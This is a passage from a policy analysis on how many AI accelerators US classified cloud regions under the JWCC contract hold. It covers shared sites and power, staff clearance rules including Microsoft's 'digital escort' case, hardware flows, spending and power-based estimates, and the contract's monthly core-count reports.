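**Field devices.** JWCC requires each company to offer at least one rugged computer that a person can carry or mount on a vehicle and that is approved for use at every classification level. Two units of the same model can therefore look identical from the outside while one holds unclassified data and the other holds secret data. These devices keep working without a network connection, and the contract exempts disconnected ones from the rule that the company must keep control of its equipment. A company may know how many devices it has supplied but not where they are or whether they still work.

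A device small enough to carry can hold only a few accelerators, so a count could be limited to devices above a minimum size. The contract also calls for a transportable data center, which the military can set up at an airfield or on an aircraft carrier. The work statement puts no upper limit on its size. A count that covered only fixed buildings would miss this data center, and the military could move one large enough to matter between inspections.

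## What classified regions share with commercial ones: sites, staff and hardware

A classified region has its own machines, but it can share a campus and a power substation with a commercial data center. It uses the same chip models as commercial regions and much of the same software. The rules are strictest for staff, but the best-documented failure to keep military and commercial work apart involved staff.

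### Sites

The Department of Defense's pre-award work statement lets a company put unclassified, secret and top-secret data centers in the same place, as long as the classified ones meet the requirements for a facility clearance. DISA's revised version still allows this. The clause mentions neither separate utilities nor a minimum distance between buildings, although the contract's security plan may add conditions.

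A company might build a separate classified building beside commercial ones on a large campus, or set aside one hall inside a commercial building. The work statement leaves the definition of "data center" to the security plan, so it is unclear from the clause alone whether a single hall would qualify. A separate building is easier to count from outside because it has visible walls, usually its own cooling equipment and often its own electricity meter. A hall inside a larger building may have none of these.

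The contract documents show that companies may share sites, but not where or how often they do. Staff may handle classified material only at locations listed in the contract, but neither version of the work statement contains addresses, because officials fill in the list after the award. The names of AWS's secret regions, Secret-East and Secret-West, indicate only which part of the country each is in.

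A company that builds classified data centers on its commercial sites can use the land, guards, maintenance crews and grid connection it already has there. A new grid connection for a large data center can take years. But a busy commercial site also brings builders, delivery drivers and other people without clearances close to the classified machines, so some companies may prefer to keep classified and commercial data centers apart.

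Buildings on a shared campus often have part of their electricity supply in common. A high-voltage line runs to a substation, which lowers the voltage and distributes power to the buildings. Each building usually has its own transformers, batteries and backup generators. JWCC requires separate power grids only between data centers at the same classification level, so a classified building can share a substation with a commercial neighbor.

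Cooling is more often separate, because chillers and pumps usually serve the building they stand beside. But neighboring buildings may share a water supply or treatment plant, and some campuses pipe chilled water from a central plant. Campus-wide electricity or water figures then combine classified and commercial use.

Even a small error in such figures can hide a classified building. Suppose a campus draws 300 megawatts, of which the classified building uses 15 and the commercial buildings use 285. An outsider who overestimates commercial use by 5% gets:

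285 × 1.05 = 299.25 megawatts

That leaves less than 1 megawatt for the classified building, so the estimate counts almost none of its accelerators. The company can avoid this problem if it meters each building. If the classified machines occupy one hall of a commercial building, the company needs readings for that hall or for individual racks.

### Staff

People who perform or support JWCC work must be US citizens unless the security plan provides otherwise. They also need a clearance that matches their task. An interim clearance, which the government can grant before it finishes investigating someone, is enough.

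| Work | Clearance required |
|---|---|
| Managing the contract | Top secret, with access to compartmented information |
| Providing and supporting secret services | Secret |
| Providing and supporting top-secret services | Top secret, with access to compartmented information |
| Field devices, advice and training | Depends on the job, up to top secret with compartmented access |

Secret access requires a background investigation from the past ten years, and top-secret access requires one from the past six. If the government suspends someone's access, the company must remove that person from jobs that require it. An employee who keeps the inventory of a commercial data center therefore needs clearance to do the same work in the classified hall next door.

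However, counting chips does not require reading data. The work statement calls a person who can physically reach the hardware but cannot access its data a "nearsider". A nearsider who installs servers could count accelerators, but would still need a clearance, because the staff rules cover everyone who supports a classified service, whether or not they can log in.

A cleared employee who knew the number could not freely share it, either. The companies must not share nonpublic government information without authorization, even if it is unclassified, and that includes information about the military's data processing. This rule might not cover a plain count of company-owned machines, but an employee would be unwise to assume that it doesn't.

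The staff rules are harder to apply to software. JWCC requires services in a classified region to behave like their commercial equivalents, and companies send security updates to the region from less classified systems. Engineers who write code for the commercial cloud can therefore affect a classified region without entering it. The work statement does not specify how much of ordinary software development the citizenship rule covers.

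### Microsoft's digital escorts

In July 2025 ProPublica, an American investigative news organization, reported that Microsoft had used engineers in China to help maintain Defense Department computer systems for nearly a decade. The Pentagon required people who handled its sensitive data to be US citizens or permanent residents. But Microsoft relied on a global workforce, with large operations in China, India and the European Union. So it hired "digital escorts," US-based workers with security clearances who carried out the foreign engineers' instructions.

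An engineer who needed to update a firewall or fix a bug would briefly describe the job to an escort and supply the commands, which the escort copied and pasted into the government's cloud. The engineer never logged in, so the arrangement's safety depended on whether the escort could recognize a harmful command.

Many escorts lacked that ability. Matthew Erickson, a former Microsoft engineer who had worked on the system, told ProPublica that an escort would have no idea if a script called "fix_servers.sh" did something malicious. A current escort agreed, saying "we really can't tell." Around 2016, when Microsoft used contacts from the defense contractor Lockheed Martin to hire escorts, the project manager warned that the relatively low pay would not attract people with the right skills. A former Microsoft employee who worked on cybersecurity strategy had also opposed using escorts, considering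 it too risky.

Microsoft replied that its global workers had no direct access to customer data or systems and that its practices met government requirements. It said escorts received training in protecting data and using the commands. Insight Global, a contractor that supplied escorts, said it checked candidates' technical skills in interviews. Pradeep Nair, a former Microsoft vice president who said he had helped develop the system, argued that audit logs and other safeguards kept the risk minimal.

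DISA gave a similar defense, saying that the foreign experts only advised authorized administrators, who did the work themselves. The administrators did enter the commands, but an administrator who runs code without understanding it gives the adviser much of the control, and logs are most useful after damage has occurred.

Harry Coker, a former senior official at the CIA and the National Security Agency, said an intelligence operative would see the arrangement as a way to gain extremely valuable access. Jeremy Daum of Yale Law School said Chinese citizens and companies would find it hard to refuse a direct request from their country's security services. These are good reasons to call the system vulnerable, but ProPublica did not report that anyone had used it to steal data or plant malicious code.

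### Which systems the escorts worked on

ProPublica reported that the data was in the most sensitive category below classified, which corresponds to IL4 and IL5 on the Pentagon's scale. It included material that directly supports military operations, and the government says a leak or loss of data in this category could have catastrophic effects. The platform was Azure Government, which is separate from Microsoft's secret and top-secret clouds.

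ProPublica's reporting therefore does not show that the escort system reached classified regions. JWCC's rules also suggest that the levels differ in this respect. At the unclassified levels, DISA's revised work statement requires companies to tag or separate the logs of everything that staff do, directly or indirectly, under an approved "oversight team." The security plan defines that term, but the provision appears to be meant for supervised work roughly like the escort system. The work statement contains no equivalent for secret or top-secret services, where all support staff need a clearance.

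The case still matters for classified regions because they share software with commercial ones. A harmful change to a commercial product's code could reach a secret region in an ordinary update, without an escort there running any commands. The automatic checks on data entering the region might catch the change, but they are supposed to let through updates from the company's own engineers.

It is also unclear whether the other three JWCC companies used escorts. AWS and Google declined to comment on the record, and Oracle did not respond.

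### What Microsoft told the government

Microsoft maintained that it had disclosed the escort system in the security plans it submitted to the government. In August 2025 ProPublica obtained one of these, a 125-page plan for Azure Government dated February 28 of that year. About two-thirds of the way through, it stated that a screened operator would escort any "non-screened personnel" who requested access. It did not mention that these personnel could be foreigners working abroad, that Microsoft had engineers in China, or that the escorts could be employees of a staffing company.

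DISA reviewed and accepted the plan, which mentioned escorts but did not make clear whom they were escorting. John Sherman, the Pentagon's chief information officer under President Biden, had not heard of digital escorts until ProPublica contacted him. He later blamed the gap on officials "not asking the perfect question" of the company.

Microsoft hired an outside assessor, Kratos, to guide it through the approval process and assess it annually, but this did not close the gap. Microsoft said it had demonstrated the escort process to Kratos but not directly to federal officials. Companies that want to sell cloud services to the government normally choose and pay their own assessors, which a former official compared to a restaurant hiring its own health inspector. Kratos strongly denied that its clients could buy approval and said an independent body had audited its impartiality. It did not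 say whether Microsoft's plan had accurately documented the escort system.

The same weakness could affect a declared chip count. A company asked to count the "accelerators in classified regions" might leave out spare servers, machines installed but not switched on, or equipment owned by another company, and each omission could fit the wording of the request. For the count to be useful, the request would need to specify whether to include each of these. An assessor the company did not choose would make the count more credible.

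### The new rules

Microsoft announced in July 2025 that it would stop using engineers in China to support Pentagon cloud systems. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth went further and wrote that engineers from any foreign country should never maintain or access the department's systems. But in August his office told ProPublica that escorted foreign engineers might be an acceptable risk for "infrastructure support," depending on their country of origin. They would be able to view systems but not operate them.

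In September, according to ProPublica, the Pentagon updated its security requirements to exclude staff from adversarial countries but allow other foreigners to work under escort. Escorts must now be technically qualified in the system or code they supervise. The company must also keep detailed logs of who the escort and the foreign worker were, their countries of origin, the commands they ran and the settings they changed. These requirements address the complaint that escorts could not understand the work they were supervising, though a company may struggle to find enough people with both a clearance and the expertise.

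The annual defense policy law that President Trump signed in December 2025 requires the defense secretary to bar people from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea from direct or indirect access to the department's cloud systems, ProPublica reported. The ban on indirect access matters because Microsoft had defended its use of foreign engineers by saying they lacked direct access. The secretary also had to brief the congressional defense committees on security incidents and whether the controls work by June 1, 2026, and must do so annually for three more years.

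It is less clear what the Pentagon learned about technology companies' past use of foreign staff. A review of the practice ended in August 2025 with a list of possible actions, which the department declined to describe. Hegseth also announced an investigation into whether Microsoft's engineers in China had compromised national security, and ordered an outside audit of the escort program. When the law passed that December, the Pentagon did not respond to ProPublica's question about the status of the investigation and the audit.

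The law could also complicate an international count. A Chinese inspector who entered a data hall or used a company's inventory system might have "access" under the law, depending on how the Pentagon interprets the term. This could apply even at an unclassified site, because the ban covers the department's cloud systems in general.

### Hardware

Under JWCC's commercial parity requirement, each company must offer the military hardware the same as or equivalent to what it offers commercial customers, at every classification level. This includes accelerators and new generations of equipment. The companies had 18 months from the award, until June 2024, to comply. The contracting officer can approve exceptions, and the rule does not cover products that procurement law bars the military from buying.

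The parity requirement covers the kinds of hardware offered, not the quantity. A company could meet it with 50,000 of a certain accelerator in a commercial region and 50 in a secret region. An inspector therefore cannot identify a classified chip by its model or work out the number of classified chips from the number of commercial ones.

New accelerators probably arrive later in classified regions than in commercial ones. Under the revised work statement, a company has 30 days after a commercial launch to submit a new service to the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program, the government-wide approval scheme for cloud services. After approval, it has another 30 days to submit the service to DISA. If a service needs the intelligence agencies' approval, the company has 30 days from the launch to submit it to those agencies' security officials. The deadlines don't cover the government's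 reviews, which take additional time.

A company cannot use a commercial accelerator in a classified region without physically moving it there. A classified region also has a much smaller pool of machines that other customers have stopped using than a commercial region does. JWCC still requires companies to set up services for classified users at least as fast as they do on average for commercial ones. This gives companies another reason to keep spare machines in classified regions, besides the requirement to keep running after losing a data center. The work statement does not specify how much spare capacity a company needs.

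### From the factory to the classified hall

Even an accelerator that ends up in a top-secret region begins as an ordinary commercial product. A factory makes the chips, and a server builder mounts several in each server with other processors, memory and network equipment. The cloud company receives the servers at a warehouse or directly at a data center. Google and Amazon also design their own accelerators, so they are involved with those chips from the start.

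| Stage | Status of the accelerator |
|---|---|
| Chip factory | Ordinary commercial product |
| Server builder | Ordinary commercial product, now part of a server |
| Company warehouse | Normally still commercial, though the company may have assigned it to a classified region |
| Classified hall, before use | In a cleared facility that only approved people can enter |
| Classified hall, in use | Part of a system that handles classified data |

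The work statement does not specify when a server stops being an ordinary commercial item. The most practical approach is to count servers when they enter the classified hall. Before then, the company can still send them elsewhere, so a count based on purchase orders or warehouse assignments could become inaccurate at the last minute. Counting servers only after they first handle classified data would miss machines waiting for approval and spares that have never run.

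Under JWCC, a company must control the hardware it uses for the contract but does not have to own it. It can instead have an agreement with the owner that gives it unrestricted physical access and the ability to make changes within eight hours of a government request. The Pentagon can ask for proof of these arrangements at any time. An accelerator in a secret region could therefore appear in the accounts of a leasing company that has no contract with the Pentagon, and a survey of the four companies' own assets would miss it.

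When the Pentagon supplies a company with encryption hardware, the company must submit an annual list of makes, models and serial numbers. The rule covers only government property, so the list excludes the company's own accelerators. But it shows that a company can keep such a list for classified work and share it with the government.

### Equipment that leaves

The work statement has no rule against returning accelerators to commercial use after they enter classified halls, though such a rule would make counting them simpler. Its specific provisions on disposal and reuse cover only field devices. A company may dispose of these devices or, after following the security plan's procedures, reuse them. The Pentagon can check how well the company wipes and reconfigures them, and the company must report how many are lost, destroyed or no longer working.

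For hardware in fixed data centers, the work statement refers companies to the security plan, but it requires them to replace old generations of equipment, so accelerators must eventually leave classified halls. A company might destroy them, store them in a cleared building, move them to another classified region or, if security officials agreed, return them to its commercial cloud.

There is less security reason to destroy an accelerator than a storage drive. An accelerator's main memory loses its contents when the power is off, although other components on the board may retain settings or small amounts of data. The military must be able to control the encryption keys for stored data, and destroying a key makes the data unreadable. Officials could still decide that no hardware from a top-secret hall should return to ordinary use, because a mistake would do serious harm and an old accelerator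 is worth much less than a new one.

The rule that officials choose affects the arithmetic:

accelerators installed = accelerators delivered − accelerators removed

Suppose a company has delivered 10,000 accelerators to a secret region, then destroyed 2,000 of them and returned 500 to commercial use. The region now holds 7,500, so a count of deliveries alone would be a third too high. If an inspector also counted the chips in the company's commercial halls, the 500 returned accelerators would be counted twice.

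A ban on returning accelerators to commercial use would eliminate the double counting. The inspector would still need to know how many the company had destroyed, but deliveries alone would give a reliable maximum. Records of removals probably exist, because each company must give the Pentagon a plan for replacing its hardware, and DISA's surveillance plan calls for periodic reviews of the company's compliance.

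Such a ban would not stop a company from moving chips the other way. It could transfer some of the accelerators in a commercial hall to a classified one after inspectors had counted them. If the two halls were on the same campus, the chips would not need to leave the site, so an outsider watching the roads would not see the transfer.

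## How many AI chips the classified regions hold

There appears to be no official public count of the accelerators in classified regions, either for any one company or for all four. Spending under JWCC suggests that the military rents at most a few thousand to the low tens of thousands of them for classified work. Amazon's planned government data centers could add several hundred thousand more, but there is little sign so far that the company has installed them.

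### Chips and models known to be there

An AI model in a classified region is good evidence that the region has accelerators. Large language models run too slowly on ordinary processors to serve many people, and a closed region cannot send the work to chips outside it.

AWS has offered AI models in its top-secret cloud since January 2025. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock launches with Claude 3.5 Sonnet* (2025) announced that Bedrock, the company's service for running AI models, was available there with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and an Amazon model that helps computers search text by meaning. Bedrock customers send requests to a model without choosing the hardware, so the launch does not reveal which chips AWS installed or how many. A few servers with eight accelerators each might be enough to offer a model to a small number of users.

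At the secret level, AWS advertises generative AI, machine learning and high-performance computing to organizations with clearances. Amazon has also named its own Trainium chips and Nvidia's accelerators as part of a planned expansion of its government regions, but it did not specify which accelerators its classified regions already had.

JWCC's parity rule gives some reason to expect that the classified clouds of Microsoft, Google and Oracle have the same chips as their commercial ones. The rule is weaker evidence than a working AI model in a classified cloud, because the Pentagon can grant exceptions.

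| Date | Where | What is known |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | AWS, top secret | Claude 3.5 Sonnet and an Amazon text-search model available |
| November 2025 | AWS, secret and top secret | Trainium and Nvidia chips planned, along with Claude, Amazon's Nova models and open-weight models |
| December 2025 | Google and Oracle, Navy orders up to IL6 | Services include generative AI, though not necessarily at the secret level |
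| June 2026 | AWS, secret | Generative AI offered to defense contractors |
| September 2026 | Military's classified systems, cloud company not stated | OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok in use on Maven |

Maven Smart System, in the last row, is Palantir software that helps military staff combine intelligence and choose targets. It ran on Anthropic's models until a contract dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Anthropic wanted terms that would keep its models out of mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon insisted on being able to use them for "all lawful purposes" and then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld the designation on September 25, 2026, and Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026).

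Emil Michael, the under secretary of defense for research and engineering, said on September 10 that the Pentagon had moved about 90% of the work on classified systems from Anthropic's models to other companies' models and would move the rest by the end of the month. He also said that relying on a single model had been a mistake (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

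The dispute changed which models the military uses, but may not have changed the number of chips. An Nvidia accelerator that ran Claude can run ChatGPT with different software. Moving a model to or from Trainium takes more engineering, so some work may have shifted to different chips or to another company's cloud, though Michael's remarks do not establish whether it did.

Using several models could increase the number of accelerators a region needs. Each model has to stay loaded in the memory of its own set of accelerators while it is available to users. A commercial cloud can spread the cost of a rarely used model over customers around the world, but a classified region has far fewer users.

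Announcements about GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general-purpose AI platform, are not evidence about classified regions. *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) reported that the Pentagon had approved ChatGPT for unclassified work in August.

### An estimate from spending

Cloud customers usually pay for accelerators by the hour, so a spending total implies an average number of chips:

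average accelerators = spending ÷ (hourly price × hours in the period)

JWCC orders had passed $3.9 billion by the end of September 2025, as Perez reported. At least 40% of an earlier total was for secret and top-secret work, according to the breakdown in MeriTalk, and 40% of $3.9 billion is $1.56 billion. Suppose military offices spent all of it on accelerators at $5 an hour, over the 2.8 years (about 24,500 hours) since the award:

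$1.56 billion ÷ ($5 × 24,500) ≈ 12,700 accelerators

Obligations give a lower and more realistic figure. They reached about $1 billion by September 2026, 3.75 years (about 32,850 hours) after the award, and 40% of that is $400 million:

$400 million ÷ ($5 × 32,850) ≈ 2,400 accelerators

The $5 price is an assumption, but a sourced figure could be worked out from what an accelerator costs its owner. Epoch AI puts the capital cost of Amazon's New Carlisle data center in Indiana, which Anthropic uses, at $35 billion for computing power equal to about 700,000 H100s. That is about $50,000 per H100-equivalent, including the building and its equipment. According to Epoch AI's methodology, Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips alone have sold for an average of about $25,000, and AI chips likely last three to six years.

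To recover $50,000, the company needs to charge about $1 an hour over six years of continuous use, or about $2 an hour over three. These prices leave out electricity, staff, idle time and profit, so a company would normally charge more.

| Hourly price | Accelerators, from order values | Accelerators, from obligations |
|---|---|---|
| $1 (capital cost over six years) | 63,600 | 12,200 |
| $2 (capital cost over three years) | 31,800 | 6,100 |
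| $5 (assumed rental price) | 12,700 | 2,400 |

The first row is close to a maximum because it assumes the companies rent out chips for less than the chips cost to run. Even at that price, the obligations would pay for only 12,200 accelerators. With the upper estimate of $625 million for classified obligations, the maximum would be about 19,000.

The true number is probably well below these figures, because the classified contract lines pay for much more than accelerators. If a fifth of the $400 million went to accelerators at $5 an hour, the average would be about 500 accelerators. No public breakdown shows the actual fraction.

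An average since 2022 understates recent use. Total obligations rose from about $354 million in June 2025 to about $1 billion in September 2026, an average of about $517 million a year. If 40% of that was classified, and all of the classified spending paid for accelerators at $5 an hour each, it would have covered an average of about 4,700 accelerators over those 15 months. The two totals come from different databases, so the rate of growth is uncertain, but spending has clearly accelerated.

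The Navy's one-year order with AWS, which covers only secret-level services, is worth up to $7.5 million. The full amount would rent about 170 accelerators around the clock at $5 an hour each if the Navy bought nothing else. Renting thousands would take dozens of orders this size, or a few much larger ones.

### Why the installed number could be higher

The spending estimate measures what military offices rent under JWCC. The companies may have installed many more accelerators than those offices rent, partly because they keep spare machines and partly because JWCC is only one source of demand.

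The intelligence agencies are probably the largest omission. Besides their shared C2E contract, the National Security Agency has its own cloud contract with AWS, called Wild and Stormy, Washington Technology reported. If C2E were worth $30 billion over its 15 years, in line with the CIA's early talk of tens of billions, it would average $2 billion a year. If a quarter of that paid for accelerators at $5 an hour each, the agencies would be renting about 11,400 of them. These figures are only illustrative, but they suggest that the intelligence agencies could easily rent more than the Pentagon does through JWCC.

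An agency's payments to AWS understate how much computing it uses when credits cover some of the bill. In June 2026 AWS offered the 18 US intelligence agencies up to $1 billion in credits through October 2030 to help them move their systems to its cloud. In August 2025 it had made a similar offer of discounts worth up to $1 billion to agencies across the government.

Defense contractors and the nuclear weapons agency, the NNSA, also use AWS's secret-level cloud services, and their spending does not count toward JWCC. The cloud companies might also have installed chips in 2026 for orders they expect in 2027. For these reasons, the spending estimate is a poor guide to how many AI chips the classified regions hold, though a reasonable guide to how many the Pentagon pays for through JWCC.

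### An estimate from Amazon's building plan

On November 24, 2025, Amazon announced that it would invest up to $50 billion in AI and supercomputing for the US government (date from SiliconANGLE, *Amazon announces $50B investment to expand AI and supercomputing capabilities*, 2025). It plans to add nearly 1.3 gigawatts of computing capacity across its AWS Top Secret, AWS Secret and AWS GovCloud regions, the last of which hold unclassified government data. Amazon did not say how many chips this would include or how the capacity would be split among the three.

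The power figure allows a rough conversion. An H100 has a rated power of 700 watts, according to Epoch AI's chip data. A data center also needs power for other processors, networking and cooling, and as a result it typically draws about twice the rated power of its accelerators, as Epoch AI notes. That comes to 1.4 kilowatts per H100. Many newer Nvidia chips have a rated power of 1,000 watts or more, so 2 kilowatts is a reasonable figure for them:

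1.3 gigawatts ÷ 2 kilowatts = 650,000 accelerators

1.3 gigawatts ÷ 1.4 kilowatts ≈ 930,000 accelerators

How many of these would be in classified regions depends on the unpublished split. The table shows what two possible shares would mean.

| Share of the capacity in classified regions | At 2 kilowatts each | At 1.4 kilowatts each |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65,000 | 93,000 |
| 50% | 325,000 | 464,000 |
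| 100% | 650,000 | 929,000 |

There is little basis for choosing between 10% and 50%. Classified work made up 40% to 50% of JWCC orders by value, which might suggest the higher figure, but the $50 billion also has to cover the civilian agencies and contractors that use GovCloud, many of which have no classified work.

The number of chips also depends on their type. Amazon's Trainium2 has a rated power of only 500 watts, so 1.3 gigawatts could run about 1.3 million of them, 40% more than if the chips were H100s. Each has about two-thirds of an H100's computing speed, though, so together they would equal about 880,000 H100s, which is slightly less computing power than the same 1.3 gigawatts would provide with H100s.

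Existing data centers give a better way to convert power into H100-equivalents, because they don't require guessing which chip Amazon will use. New Carlisle has about 1.1 gigawatts of power capacity for its 700,000 H100-equivalents. At that ratio, the 1.3 gigawatts in Amazon's government plan would provide about 830,000. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee uses newer Nvidia chips and gets more computing per watt. Epoch AI expected it to reach 1.1 million H100-equivalents in July 2026, and its computing hardware can now draw about 946 megawatts. At that ratio, Amazon's plan would provide about 1.5 million.

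Part of this difference comes from what each power figure includes. The Colossus 2 figure leaves out cooling, and Amazon has not said whether its 1.3 gigawatts does too. If Amazon's figure includes cooling, the plan would yield fewer accelerators than the Colossus 2 ratio of chips to power suggests. Chips delivered in 2027 or 2028 should also do more work per watt than today's, which would push total computing power back up.

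The announced cost of $50 billion is consistent with the range of 830,000 to 1.5 million H100-equivalents, since it would pay for about 1 million at New Carlisle's cost of $50,000 each. Amazon therefore seems to have budgeted for accelerators as well as buildings and power lines. But the cost and power are both upper figures, and some of the supercomputing capacity may go to ordinary processors for scientific simulations.

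### Who would pay for it

Current JWCC spending could not pay for even the smaller classified share. Renting 65,000 accelerators year-round would cost customers about $570 million a year at $1 an hour each, or about $2.8 billion at $5 an hour. Obligations under JWCC have averaged about $300 million a year for all cloud services, across all classification levels and all four companies.

Amazon must therefore expect either much more military demand or large customers elsewhere, and both are plausible. The Pentagon wants the successor to JWCC to include AI at every classification level and services for training models, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon's JWCC follow-on would create cloud marketplace, expand AI and edge computing*. The intelligence agencies and the NNSA could also buy a lot of computing.

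Demand for computing could rise quickly if military staff got better access to AI agents, because software that calls a model all day uses far more computing than a person typing questions. One official told Vincent that GenAI.mil had no API, the connection that lets other software call a model automatically, and that 20 minutes with Claude at home could replace four hours on government systems. The official was talking about an unclassified platform, and classified systems may have different restrictions.

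Amazon could also build less than it announced. "Up to $50 billion" sets no minimum, and accelerators without government customers would tie up money that could earn more in Amazon's commercial regions.

### What Amazon has built so far

Amazon planned to break ground in 2026. Washington Technology reported that on June 30 of that year Dave Levy, AWS's vice president for the public sector, still described 1.3 gigawatts as "the goal." As of early December 2026, there seem to be no public reports of a data center completed under the plan.

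That is not surprising, since the largest AI data centers take up to two years to go from empty land to operation, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. If Amazon started on new sites in 2026, the first would probably open in 2027 or 2028. It could add accelerators sooner by putting them in its existing data centers, and an outsider might not notice.

AWS has opened Secret-West, its second secret region, according to ExecutiveBiz's *AWS Launches Second US Secret Cloud Region*. AWS announced the region five months before the $50 billion plan, so its opening is not evidence of progress on that plan. Any accelerators there add to the current total, but AWS has not said how many there are.

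### The share of American computing

The world had acquired AI chips equal to about 20.2 million H100s by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI Data Center* (2026). Epoch AI gave a lower figure, 15 million or more, in January 2026. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. If growth continued at that pace, the world had nearly 50 million H100-equivalents by early December 2026.

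A second calculation gives a similar result. Epoch AI estimated that the stock tripled during 2025, so about 13.5 million H100-equivalents were added that year. Sales have been growing about 2.5-fold a year, so 2026 would add about 34 million and bring the total to about 54 million at the end of December.

Epoch AI estimates from customs records that about 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States. That would put the American stock at about 36 million H100-equivalents. The table compares this with the estimates for classified regions, counting each accelerator rented under JWCC as one H100.

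| Computing power | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Classified use under JWCC, from obligations at $5 an hour | 2,400 |
| Classified use under JWCC, from order values at $5 an hour | 12,700 |
| Amazon's plan, if 10% is classified | 83,000 to 150,000 |
| Amazon's plan, if 50% is classified | 415,000 to 750,000 |
| Colossus 2 | 1.1 million |
| United States, December 2026 | About 36 million |
| World, December 2026 | About 50 million |

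Classified use under JWCC is therefore tiny by commercial standards. The 2,400 accelerators are about 1/15,000 of the American stock, and even the 19,000 that the military could have rented at cost would be about 1/1,900. If the estimate of the price, the classified share or the American stock were off by a factor of two, this use would still be well below 1%.

It is less certain whether all classified regions together hold more than one in a thousand American accelerators, which is now about 36,000 H100-equivalents. JWCC use is probably below that number, but the intelligence agencies' accelerators and the companies' spare machines could push the total above it. The companies could easily supply that many. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned about 14 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, or 71% of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI.

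A share of one in ten can be ruled out with much more confidence. It would take about 3.6 million H100-equivalents, which would cost around $180 billion at New Carlisle's prices and need at least 3 gigawatts for the computing hardware alone. That is more than the current capacity of the three largest AI data centers combined. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts New Carlisle at 1,037 megawatts, Colossus 2 at 946 and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, at 824. Each capacity estimate has about an 80% chance of being within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

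The cost is better evidence against such a large hidden stock than the lack of a matching site on a map. As of March 2026, Epoch AI had located only 5.2 million of the world's 20.2 million H100-equivalents, and it focuses on sites planned to reach about 100 megawatts or more. The accelerators rented for classified work under JWCC might need less than 20 megawatts in total, spread over a dozen or more data centers, so they would not appear in Epoch's data even if nobody tried to hide them.

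Amazon plans 1.3 gigawatts of capacity for all of AWS's government regions. If all of it were running today and half were classified, the classified part would hold 1% to 2% of American AI computing power. If 10% were classified, that part would hold 0.2% to 0.4%. Both shares would probably be smaller by the time Amazon finished, because commercial capacity is growing fast. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin alone should reach about 2.26 gigawatts in 2028, well above the total planned for AWS's government regions.

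Even if 90% of the new capacity went to GovCloud, Amazon's plan would put roughly 100,000 H100-equivalents in classified regions, about as many as the largest AI data center in the world, Colossus 1, had in September 2024. AWS would probably divide them among several sites, which would make it harder to train one model on all of them but would matter less for running existing models.

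## The count the contract already requires

Outsiders have to estimate the number of accelerators in classified regions from spending and electricity. The Pentagon should know more, because each JWCC company must send it a monthly report on how many processor cores are in use and how many are free. The requirement is in section 5.1.6.1.2 of the Department of Defense's pre-award work statement and, with almost the same wording, in section 5.1.6.2.2 of a later revision. That revision was written for a start date of November 28, 2022, ten days before the actual one, so the signed contracts probably contain the requirement too, though details may differ.

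### What each company must report

In the monthly report, the company first lists the total value of every task order, the status of the work and the amount spent so far. It then gives three kinds of usage figures.

| Kind | What the company reports |
|---|---|
| Computing | Physical processor cores in use, and physical cores available for future use |
| Storage | Megabytes used and megabytes available, averaged over the month |
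| Network | Megabytes of traffic into and out of the company's infrastructure, with JWCC traffic compared to commercial traffic |

A core is a part of a processor that carries out calculations. The report must count physical cores because cloud customers usually rent virtual machines, which are software imitations of computers, and one physical server can run many of them. The requirement covers general-purpose processors (CPUs), GPUs and any other type of processor, so the count must include Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips.

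The company must give the number of free cores in total and for each availability zone. The wording is unclear about whether the company must also break down the cores in use by zone.

All the figures must be broken down by cloud service and by contract line, for the month, the year and the life of the contract. The company also has to express JWCC use as a percentage of its total use and capacity, commercial and non-commercial. With that percentage, the Pentagon can work out the size of the company's whole cloud:

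total capacity = JWCC use ÷ JWCC share of capacity

If military offices use 8,800 accelerators and these make up 0.44% of the company's capacity, the company has 2 million in total. The US government would therefore learn a great deal about both the commercial and the classified stock of accelerators from complete reports by all four companies.

### From the report to a separate count

JWCC has different contract lines for unclassified, secret and top-secret services, so an official could assemble a separate count from the reports without asking the companies for a new kind of record:

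1. Take the computing figures for the secret and top-secret service lines.
2. Within those lines, keep the services that run on accelerators and leave out field devices, which are not part of a region.
3. Add the free accelerators in the availability zones of classified regions.
4. Convert cores into chips.
5. Repeat this for the other three companies and add the results.

The third step depends on the zone figures. A free accelerator belongs to no task order, so no contract line identifies it as secret or top secret. Its zone shows its classification, because a classified region holds no commercial machines.

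The table applies these steps to an invented company with 2 million accelerators. It assumes that the company has already converted cores into chips.

| Level | In use under JWCC | Free | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclassified | 6,000 | 90,000 | Left out |
| Secret | 2,000 | 500 | 2,500 |
| Top secret | 800 | 300 | 1,100 |
| Separate count | 2,800 | 800 | 3,600 |

The classified total is 3,600 accelerators, or 0.18% of the company's stock.

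The second step is hard because the requirement names CPUs and GPUs but does not clearly oblige the company to report them separately. The breakdown by service helps with cores in use, because a server with GPUs is normally a different catalog item from one without them, so an official can tell which of those cores belong to GPUs. It doesn't help with free cores, which nobody has rented as part of a service. Unless the company lists processor types separately, an official can't tell whether a secret region's free cores are mostly GPUs or mostly CPUs.

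### Cores, chips and computing speed

The fourth step depends on what counts as a core, which the work statement does not define. This causes little trouble for CPUs, because manufacturers use the word in much the same way, but its possible meanings for accelerators differ greatly.

An Nvidia H100 has 132 processing units, each of which contains 128 small arithmetic cores, for a total of 16,896. The chip's core count could be either 132 or 16,896. Google's TPU v5p has only two cores, each much larger than an Nvidia core. The table shows what a company with 1,000 of each chip might report.

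| What the company counts | 1,000 H100s | 1,000 TPU v5ps | Reported total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processing units | 132,000 | 2,000 | 134,000 |
| Arithmetic cores | 16,896,000 | 2,000 | 16,898,000 |
| Chips | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |

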